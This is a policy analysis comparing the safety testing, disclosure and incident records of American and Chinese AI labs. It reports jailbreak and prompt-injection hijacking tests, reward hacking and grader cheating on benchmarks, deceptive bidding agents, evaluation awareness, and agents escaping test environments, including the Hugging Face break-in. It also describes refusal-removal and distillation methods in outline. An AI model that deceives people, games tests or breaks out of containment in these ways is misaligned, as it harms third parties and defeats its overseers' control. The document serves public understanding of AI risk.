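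### Who checks the American labs

None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on its model in the index. In such a trial, researchers give one group the AI model and another only ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how well each does on a hard task. This is the most direct way to learn whether a model makes people more dangerous. Testing the model alone can overlook the practical laboratory skills that a beginner lacks.

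Hardly any company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. The reviewers found "no independent audit" at Anthropic and "no formal audit" at Google DeepMind. Outsiders do test American models, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers, which gives those who want another contract a reason to be lenient.

Government testers don't depend on the labs for income. UK AISI tested Opus 4.7 on a simulated attack on a corporate network, and UK AISI and CAISI both tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability. The evidence for the index contained nothing comparable for Chinese labs.

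Timing is another weakness. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A model that could escape its operators' control would be dangerous from the first day staff let it work on their computers, so a test finished just before public release would come too late to protect the employees and systems already using it.

Some important decisions also rest on judgement. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 could not yet automate AI research partly because the executive in charge of its framework had watched how employees worked with the model and thought it could not replace senior researchers. This evidence is useful and may be better than a test score, but outsiders can't repeat the observation, and the executive works for a company that wants to sell the model.

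The labs' hacking tests are becoming too easy for the newest models. Opus 4.7 solved nearly all of the puzzles that Anthropic had used in earlier rounds, and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of a professional-level set at OpenAI. Once a model gets almost everything right, the test can't show the limits of its ability, so it can't support a claim that the model falls short of a higher danger level. Both companies have added harder tests, including attacks on widely used software.

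Safety tests matter only if someone acts on the results. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could stop a release. They found no procedure at xAI linking a dangerous test result to a release decision, so its thresholds do little to constrain releases.

### Weaker promises to pause

Some American labs used to promise to stop if a model became too dangerous for their protections. Anthropic's policy of February 2026, the third major version of its framework, replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. The Future of Life Institute found similar retreats at OpenAI, whose framework lets it adjust its requirements if rivals behave differently, at Google DeepMind, which has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions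 of its framework, and at Meta, which has weakened its own.

A serious argument for the condition is that if Anthropic stopped while xAI carried on, the most capable model might soon belong to a company with much weaker safety practices. Amodei has a similar worry about Chinese labs.

But if two labs each promise to pause only when the other does, both can continue indefinitely without breaking their word. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute wants companies to restore pledges that bind them whatever their rivals do.

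In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All three wanted several companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. None of them said what would trigger or end the pause, or who would decide.

A lab can still do more than it has promised. OpenAI paused work after its agents escaped, even though its framework had become more flexible, but outsiders can't count on the company to do so again.

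The Chinese labs Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework of their own by June 2026, so they have fewer public commitments to weaken. Critics can still hold an American company to a published policy after it has been weakened. They could identify Anthropic's retreat only because it had published the earlier promise.

### Counting Chinese disclosures

SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases from the Chinese labs Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It could match a safety result to a particular model for only 31 of them (3.6%), The Indian Express reports. Only nine of those results were public by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, and the remaining 13 fit neither group.

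A disclosure counted only if it contained a specific finding about a named model, for example on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A statement that the developer had tested the model or trained it to be safe wasn't enough. This rule is sensible, since nobody can check a general assurance, but fairly generous, because a model could qualify with a single privacy result even if nobody had tested whether it could help with weapons.

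Publishing late matters more for these companies than for most because they often release model weights, which they can't recall. A test result that comes a month after release is useful to buyers but too late to inform the decision to publish the weights.

The 3.6% figure makes disclosure look rarer than it is for important models. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the total includes 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest scores one out of eight, even if the small ones can do little harm. Companies also name and divide their versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using these percentages to rank companies on safety.

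Nobody has done the same count for American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish system cards or similar reports for major launches, but a matching count would also have to include every small American model since 2021. The American share would almost certainly be higher than the Chinese 3.6%, though probably well below 100%. Comparing 3.6% with a handful of famous American system cards would be unfair to the Chinese labs.

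The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering hacking, biological risks and loss of control. This finding is more useful because it concerns only the strongest models, so small variants can't explain it. Tencent's system card for Hy4, published later in the autumn, shows that the practice has started to change.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents and their developers' safety practices, shows a similar pattern. It found a documented safety framework for one of five agents from companies incorporated in China. Five agents are too few for a meaningful percentage, and the survey could find only public documents.

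Baptista stresses in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats des tests de sécurité* that SemiAnalysis measured whether companies published test results, not whether they had tested their models privately. Some say they have. According to Arab48, DeepSeek states in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models, but SemiAnalysis left out general statements of this kind.

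### Commitments and testing in China

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese companies renewed joint safety commitments first made through CAICT, a state think tank for the technology industry. The new version put slightly more weight on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek did not take part in the second round.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies from several countries pledged to develop frameworks for managing severe AI risks, but the pledge had little effect. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories had kept it by 2025, and compliance elsewhere was "patchy". Signing raised a company's grade slightly in the Safety Index, though one reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic.

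Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published the most detailed Chinese safety framework in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework proposes "yellow lines" and "red lines" to give early warning that a model is becoming dangerous. The lab also published test results for seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between systems. Chinese researchers know how to do this work, but DeepSeek and Alibaba don't have to follow the framework.

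Research on AI safety in China has also grown quickly. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese output rose from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. A paper on detecting deception could help every lab, but customers can't learn from it whether anyone used the method on Kimi or Qwen before release.

CAICT, a state-linked Chinese institute, also tests models, but the public learns little from the results. In July 2025, it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests have found high risks, but that most of the published results don't name the model. A hospital choosing between Qwen and GLM often can't tell whether a warning applies to either one.

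China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing organisations. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. When they wrote in June 2025, the association did not appear set up to test frontier models independently.

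ByteDance may become more open. In October 2026, its AI research unit, Seed, announced an Alignment and Preparedness team and began recruiting 10 researchers, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Seed promised the team computing resources comparable to those of its frontier model teams, a large commitment for a company short of chips. It also plans to have outside institutions validate its work. The Safety Index had already credited Z.ai and Alibaba with dedicated safety teams, although a state-backed newspaper called ByteDance's the first such division at a Chinese frontier lab.

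### What publication can prove

A published test lets outsiders check a claim. They can judge whether the tasks were hard enough, repeat the test if they have access to the model, and compare the result with what the model does later. If a lab reports that its model never tries to leave a test environment and customers then see it try, the lab has to explain the difference.

A good test result doesn't show that a model is safe. The test may cover the wrong danger, or the model may behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, cautioned that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash often seemed to detect that it was being evaluated, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

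A lab's silence about its testing is harder to interpret, especially in China, where few labs publish results regardless of what they do in private. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all labs are careful. Suppose also that 60% of careful labs and 10% of careless ones publish their tests in the United States, compared with 20% and 5% in China.

| | Chance that the lab is careful if it publishes | Chance that the lab is careful if it is silent |
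|---|---|---|
| American lab | 86% | 31% |
| Chinese lab | 80% | 46% |

If an American lab publishes nothing, a reader's confidence in it should fall from 50% to 31%, while the same silence from a Chinese lab should barely change the reader's confidence. Publishing raises confidence in either kind of lab by a similar amount, so Tencent's system card is stronger evidence in its favour than MiniMax's silence is against MiniMax. If publishing becomes normal in China, silence will count more heavily against Chinese labs.

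Ranking labs by how many problems they admit can also make the most open lab look the worst. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, compares the technical papers of Chinese labs. DeepSeek has disclosed the most about its agents' misconduct during training, including an attempt to forge official system instructions, so it would rank last by this measure. MiniMax has written candidly about models that cheat on mathematical proofs but not about whether they try to leave their test environments.

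Labs don't always control what they disclose. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said future findings would appear in state databases. Colville takes this as a sign that openness in China depends on the government. American labs have more freedom to publish, but they mostly decide themselves which incidents to disclose.

Outside testing can provide some of the information a developer doesn't publish. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's model through the interface available to any customer, and took no money, free computing power or special access from the company. But Fangcun, led by chief executive Li Xiaojian, benefits commercially from demand for such tests. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* says limited access to closed models can hold researchers back, while open weights give them more to examine.

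Outsiders can test open models without depending on the developer, which is a real advantage, but only once the weights are public. American labs give some testers access before launch, when a bad result could still delay the release, but those testers often depend on the developer for access or pay. Fangcun was free to publish whatever it found about DeepSeek, but customers were already using the model by then.

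## How the models behave in tests and in real incidents

When testers give American and Chinese models the same tasks, the results don't depend on how much each developer publishes. Chinese models looked far easier to misuse in such tests in 2025. The gap has since narrowed on some measures, and American and Chinese models cheat and deceive in similar ways when they work as agents. But the agents that broke into outsiders' computers in the publicly known cases from 2026 ran on American models.

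### Harmful requests

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in material they would read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on the best American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away users' login details.

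CAISI isn't a neutral tester. It belongs to the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of American AI and "adversary AI", and said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

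However, researchers at China Unicom, a Chinese state-owned telecoms company, had already found DeepSeek's safeguards weak. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei et al., 2025) compared DeepSeek's R1 and V3 with ten other Chinese models. R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions and V3 refused 59.8%, while the best of the other models refused 77.7%. Even so, R1 gave no harmful answers, and V3 gave harmful answers to only 0.43% of the questions.

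The same paper cites a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful requests. Both results can be right because the tests were different. China Unicom based its questions on a Chinese government standard that covers topics such as discrimination and violations of official values, while the Cisco team acted as attackers. A model can therefore do fairly well on questions based on the Chinese standard and still fail completely against an attacker.

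Testers can eventually jailbreak most models, so how long it takes them is also informative. The China Media Project needed about five minutes to jailbreak DeepSeek in 2025, while UK AISI's testers spent up to seven hours on some models. OpenAI closed the China Media Project's accounts after a single attempt. An attacker has to start again each time an account is closed, which a simple pass rate doesn't show.

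Newer Chinese models do better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed American models. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, and so less useful to an attacker.

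The model's refusals seem to depend heavily on how someone words a request. CAISI asked it to turn software flaws into working attacks in ten tasks that had no openly malicious purpose, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, so a confident but wrong answer counted as much as a correct one.

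The comparison also favoured the American models in one respect. CAISI tested them with the filters that ordinary customers face, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters. The GLM-5.2 results fairly represent what someone gets by downloading the model, but they are weaker evidence about Z.ai's own service, which may block more requests.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Kimi K3, Moonshot's model, didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But the testers had turned off the filters on the American models to measure their full ability, so the test can't show which country's safeguards are stronger.

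In July, Mindgard, a British AI security company, got two of Moonshot's Kimi models to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Mindgard told Moonshot on 27 July, according to the Israeli news site Ynet, and by September Moonshot was conducting an internal review. Moonshot did not dispute the findings but criticised Mindgard for making them public.

Mindgard benefits commercially from showing that models are unsafe, but Moonshot's response makes it unlikely that Mindgard exaggerated the basic problem. The finding is serious for Moonshot, but it doesn't show which country's models are less safe without a test of the same attack on Claude or GPT.

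Testers have also compared how models handle political claims. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from state-linked media. In English, the models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. Western models did much better, but NewsGuard tested them on only two of the ten claims. These results are relevant to concerns about state influence but have little bearing on whether a model will help a hacker.

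### Cheating and deception

Agents can misbehave even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. The usual cause is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Colville recalls an early example from 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same three targets without ever finishing the race.

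Labs still train models by rewarding high scores, so reward hacking has grown with the models' abilities. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June 2026 that it is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures how often models cheat on 89 computer tasks when the solutions or the grading tests are within their reach. Each model gets the tasks under several kinds of prompt, labelled L0 to L3. At L3, the prompt forbids the model to read the folder that holds this material. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were:

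| Prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol cheated | GLM-5.2 cheated |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 14 of 88 runs (15.9%) | 22 of 88 runs (25.0%) |
| L1 | 5 of 87 runs (5.7%) | 5 of 88 runs (5.7%) |
| L2 | 0 of 89 runs | 3 of 88 runs (3.4%) |

The Chinese model cheated more at L0, but the nine-point difference has a standard error of about six, so it could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 cheated in two of 88 runs at L1. The prompt made more difference than the choice of model, since moving from L0 to L1 cut GLM-5.2's rate by 19 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 10. Clear instructions could therefore considerably reduce cheating by either model. But GLM-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each got around even the explicit ban at L3 on at least one task.

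In late September, the Alibaba business group that includes the Qwen team tested Qwen3.8 against models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. According to Colville, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the test environment in search of answers, and Qwen3.8 tried as well. Alibaba competes with Z.ai for the same customers, so it had a reason to want this ranking, but its admission about its own model is more convincing. The test did not measure whether any attempts succeeded, so it shows what the models tend to try, not how dangerous they are.

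In a wider search, Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. In one experiment from March 2026, researchers from three universities and the Chinese security company 360 had agents bid for contracts with simulated customers. Each agent had information on what its product could do and what the customer wanted.

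The agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 88% with Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. After the agents learned from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. A rate of 88% can't rise by 20 points, so either the first figures already include part of that rise or the study measured it differently. American models produced similar results.

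In another study, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested 11 agents on tasks with broken tools and missing files. Agents running on Chinese and American models alike guessed at answers or made up files instead of admitting failure. The researchers distinguish this from an ordinary factual error because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

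Reuters was looking for bad behaviour, and scientists had designed many of the experiments to provoke it, so the 20 studies can't be used to estimate how often agents deceive people in ordinary work. But they make it hard to argue that deception is a problem only in American models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that these were "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems".

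Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reported less alarming results. It tested 18 models in seven risk areas and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model crossed a red line, and all stayed in the green zone for hacking and uncontrolled AI research. Most also stayed green for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models reached yellow.

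Shanghai AI Lab helped write the framework it applied, so "no red line" partly reflects where it chose to draw the lines. The result also predates the lab's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which added harder hacking scenarios and covered five areas but left out biological and chemical risks and collusion between systems. Even that update came out before the serious incidents of 2026.

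### The American incidents

The best-known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, began while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked.

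Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had set up the evaluations wrongly, so the incidents are evidence of human carelessness as well as of the models' capabilities.

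In September, the Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. HuffPost Greece also lists Meta among the companies whose agents have broken into online services. Training models to refuse criminals' requests may do nothing to prevent such incidents, because no malicious user was involved.

### What Chinese labs admit

Chinese developers describe similar but less harmful behaviour. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek have reported that agents in training used available network connections to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek's agents also brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems because more capable agents "explore more aggressively".

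The developers of ROME, an agent from a project linked to Alibaba, said it had connected to an outside machine without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it, and Reuters found no evidence that it had established itself on the other machine.

Colville read the technical papers that Chinese labs published in 2026 and found none that disclosed an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing a security incident in a third party's systems. No independent evaluator has produced evidence of one either. Reuters also found no sign that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet or avoided being shut down.

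Thorbecke cites Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 as a sign that escaping containment isn't only an American risk. But Colville explains that the testers had misconfigured the environment, leaving some websites accessible to the model, and that K3 went straight to one of them. The test shows that K3 will use a gap in its containment if it finds one, but not that it could break out of a properly closed environment.

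### Misuse by customers

American models also have the longer record of documented misuse, including the foreign cases that Anthropic and Google reported in 2026.

Both companies can publish these reports because they can see how customers use their models, while developers of open models can't see how people use downloaded copies. Counting published cases therefore overstates criminal use of closed models relative to open ones.

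That blind spot grows as Chinese models spread. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has said it is switching to Chinese models to cut costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). In November, a report by House committee chairmen (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. The chairmen have a political case to make, since they favour building an American alternative and compare the models to Huawei's network equipment. But the difficulty of tracking use follows from how open weights work.

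The misuse reports therefore can't establish that attackers use American models more than Chinese ones.

### Why the American record is longer

People who consider American labs more dangerous can point to the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere and to the lack of similar cases in China. At least three other explanations for this difference are possible: American models are more capable, American labs run more agents, and Chinese incidents are less likely to become public. Only the last gives much reason to doubt that American labs are currently more dangerous.

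There is good evidence that the leading American models are more capable of cyberattacks than the Chinese ones. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and its Mythos Preview 57.2%. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did better than GLM-5.2, but in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

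More capable models may also look harder for ways to cheat. In one part of *Arctic-SWE* (2026), testers deliberately left openings in the environment and checked 60 runs by a model with 27 billion parameters. Its success rate rose from 50% to 65%, and 19 of its 39 successful runs exploited the openings. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.5-9B exploited them much less often. This was one small experiment, but it compares models of different sizes under the same conditions and doesn't rely on what a lab chose to disclose.

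Chinese models do misbehave in the same way when the environment makes it possible. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) tested agents in a deliberately vulnerable reconstruction of the July incident and found that they very often went beyond their permitted targets. Its examples include the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which seems to have had the tendency already and may have lacked only the skill to act on it against a well-protected target.

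Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly released American models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these figures exaggerate what any of the models could do to a well-run bank. They may be more accurate for the many real targets that are poorly protected, such as a small company with nobody monitoring its network.

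If capability is the main reason for the difference, similar Chinese incidents should soon follow. The earliest evaluations in which Claude broke into real organisations were in April 2026. Chinese models trail by an average of seven months, so they would roughly match April's American models by about November. Officials at China's internet regulator told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was only three to six months behind. If no case becomes public by the end of 2027, greater American capability will no longer be a good explanation, and either concealment or better containment will look more likely.

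Heavier use is harder to measure, partly because it depends on how many agents a lab runs, for how long and with how much freedom, which no lab publishes. The number of chatbot users is a poor substitute because the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened during the labs' own tests. The roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute probably lets American labs run many more agents.

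Suppose that agents in both countries cause incidents equally often per unit of training compute, and that American labs have had eight incidents, an invented number. Chinese labs would then average half an incident, with about a 61% chance of having none. So even a completely honest record with no Chinese cases wouldn't show that a Chinese agent is safer to run for an hour than an American one. But if American labs run 16 times as many agents, the public faces 16 times the danger from them at equal rates per agent. American agents would pose less total danger only if their incident rate were less than a sixteenth of the Chinese rate.

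Colville's argument about disclosure is the strongest objection to simply counting incidents. In the OpenAI case, the public first heard of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. In China, companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so people are less likely to hear about them from either the lab or a Chinese victim. Many Chinese labs also have no whistleblower policy.

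Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese labs had 20 serious incidents in 2026 and that each had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be about 36% (0.95^20). If American labs also had 20 incidents, each with a 50% chance of becoming public, about ten would be public. The American record would look far worse even though the two countries were equally dangerous. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

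Chinese officials sometimes add to the uncertainty. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of China's internet regulator said that models' escapes from test environments at major technology companies showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". She didn't say whether she meant American companies, Chinese ones or both, but she probably meant the American ones, because their cases were already public.

But secrecy in China can't hide every kind of incident. Chinese reporting rules don't stop a company in California or Germany from announcing an attack on it, and Hugging Face did so before it was clear who was responsible. An agent searching the internet for answers is quite likely to end up on a foreign site, as Kimi K3 did in Frontier Security's test. If Chinese agents were regularly breaking into foreign companies, some victims would probably have traced an attack to a Chinese lab by now. A few attacks could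 have gone unnoticed or been blamed on human hackers, and a break-in at a Chinese company could easily have stayed secret.

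## Open weights and copying from US models

When OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it could stop running the model until it had better protections. Moonshot could not do that with the copies of Kimi K3 that other people have downloaded. Chinese labs publish weights more often than American labs do, so this problem applies mainly to them. But the US government also accuses Chinese labs of building their models partly by copying American ones, which, if true, means that some of the danger in Chinese models originated in American labs.

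### What a developer gives up

When someone finds a jailbreak for a closed model, its developer can block it for every customer within hours, search old conversations for other people who used it, and close their accounts. In the worst case, the developer can withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch to it, but an attacker will keep the old file.

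Attackers may not need a jailbreak, because they can remove an open model's refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) describes a method that largely switched off refusals in 13 open chat models with little loss of other abilities. The method worked on models from Alibaba as well as from Google and Meta.

People also weaken safeguards by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that further training on ordinary, harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Many developers do this kind of training on Chinese models. According to Stanford HAI, 63% of the new adapted models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were derived from Chinese ones.

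Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start is a sturdier protection. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of small models, which then withstood 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge. The models could still use such information if a user supplied it. The approach would also be hard to apply to hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. All three experiments used older and mostly much smaller models than Kimi K3, so they don't show exactly how long Kimi K3's safeguards would last.

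An attacker does need hardware. A model with 750 billion weights, such as the one behind Z.ai's GLM-5.4, takes up about 375 gigabytes if each weight is stored in four bits. That is too much for a laptop, but it fits on two of Nvidia's B300 chips. Renting two cost about $14 an hour in late November, at the price quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company renting out the chips may be the only one left that could ask who the user is.

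### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

Chinese labs release open weights partly because they lack the chips to serve everyone who wants to use their models. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it admitted within days that the service was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* points out that open release gets around this shortage, because a hosting company in New York can buy the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek can't.

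Open weights also attract users abroad. A German manufacturer unwilling to send its designs to a server in Beijing can run Qwen on its own machines. Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face in September 2025. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. OpenRouter's rankings probably overstate these models' share of all AI use, since many OpenAI and Anthropic customers buy from those companies directly.

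Stanford HAI adds that researchers gain standing in their field by publishing models and that each successful open release puts pressure on competitors. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's loudest defenders of closed models until the company published its Ernie 4.5 weights in June 2025.

US and Chinese labs differ in how openly they release weights, but that can change. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, and Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Alibaba has kept the stronger version of its latest flagship closed, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only in stages. Chinese labs opened their models largely because they needed users, and a lab has less reason to give a model away once it is good enough to charge for. Stanford HAI also warns that Beijing's support for open models may not last. Anyone who ranks Chinese labs as more dangerous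 because of open weights may have to revise that ranking within a year or two.

### The case for open weights

The Hugging Face attack is also the best example of how open models can help defenders. Hall reports that the company first tried to analyse the attackers' code with commercial American models, but the models' safety restrictions blocked some of the analysis. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model.

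American labs could reduce this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, and some do give security researchers special access. But Hanna Foerster, who studies computer science at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get. Open models may also be affordable for small software companies that can't pay to run the best closed model over all their code. In July, dozens of startups asked the Trump administration not to rush into a broad ban on foreign models, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

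Outside researchers can also test open models freely, but their inspection is limited because developers rarely publish the training data and nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raises a larger objection to closed models. He doubts that a few companies should hold the most powerful AI systems. If every strong model were closed, a handful of executives, or a government that could pressure them, would decide who may use the technology. This is a good argument against banning open weights altogether, but it is much weaker for a model that could help someone create a new pathogen, because one malicious user among millions could cause a catastrophe.

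### How long a dangerous ability stays closed

How much harm an open release adds depends on what people could already get. According to Epoch AI's figures, the best open models trail the closed ones by about four months overall and by six or seven months in hacking. During that gap, only customers of the closed labs can use a new ability, and the labs can monitor how they use it. Once an open model catches up, strict safeguards on a closed model lose much of their value, because a criminal whom Anthropic turns away can download something about as good.

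This also limits what one careful lab can achieve, because the least cautious lab able to build a dangerous model determines when one is published, whichever country that lab is in. Suppose Z.ai decides that its next model is too dangerous to publish, and Moonshot publishes an equally capable one two months later. Z.ai's restraint has delayed the release of such a model by two months. If every Chinese lab held back but Meta published such a model after a year, the delay would be a year.

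Stoica concludes that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep capable models from malicious people. He is probably right about fraud and simple hacking, but it is still valuable to delay access to abilities that no open model has yet.

### How distillation works

Chinese labs may reach these abilities sooner by learning from the closed models. In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the one in training the student. A typical campaign has these steps:

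1. The lab collects questions in an area where its own model is weak, such as repairing faulty software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and asks for the reasoning as well as the answer.
3. It throws out wrong or unclear answers, often with software that checks them automatically.
4. It trains the student to predict the teacher's answers token by token, until the student can produce similar ones by itself.
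5. It may also ask the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in which they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, includes the case. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

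The method saves chips because the student doesn't have to discover good solutions by trial and error. It can't replace pre-training, though, and the student doesn't gain all of the teacher's abilities. American labs also use it, mostly to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about copying a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

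### The accusations and the replies

The NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency, CISA, made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (8 September 2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

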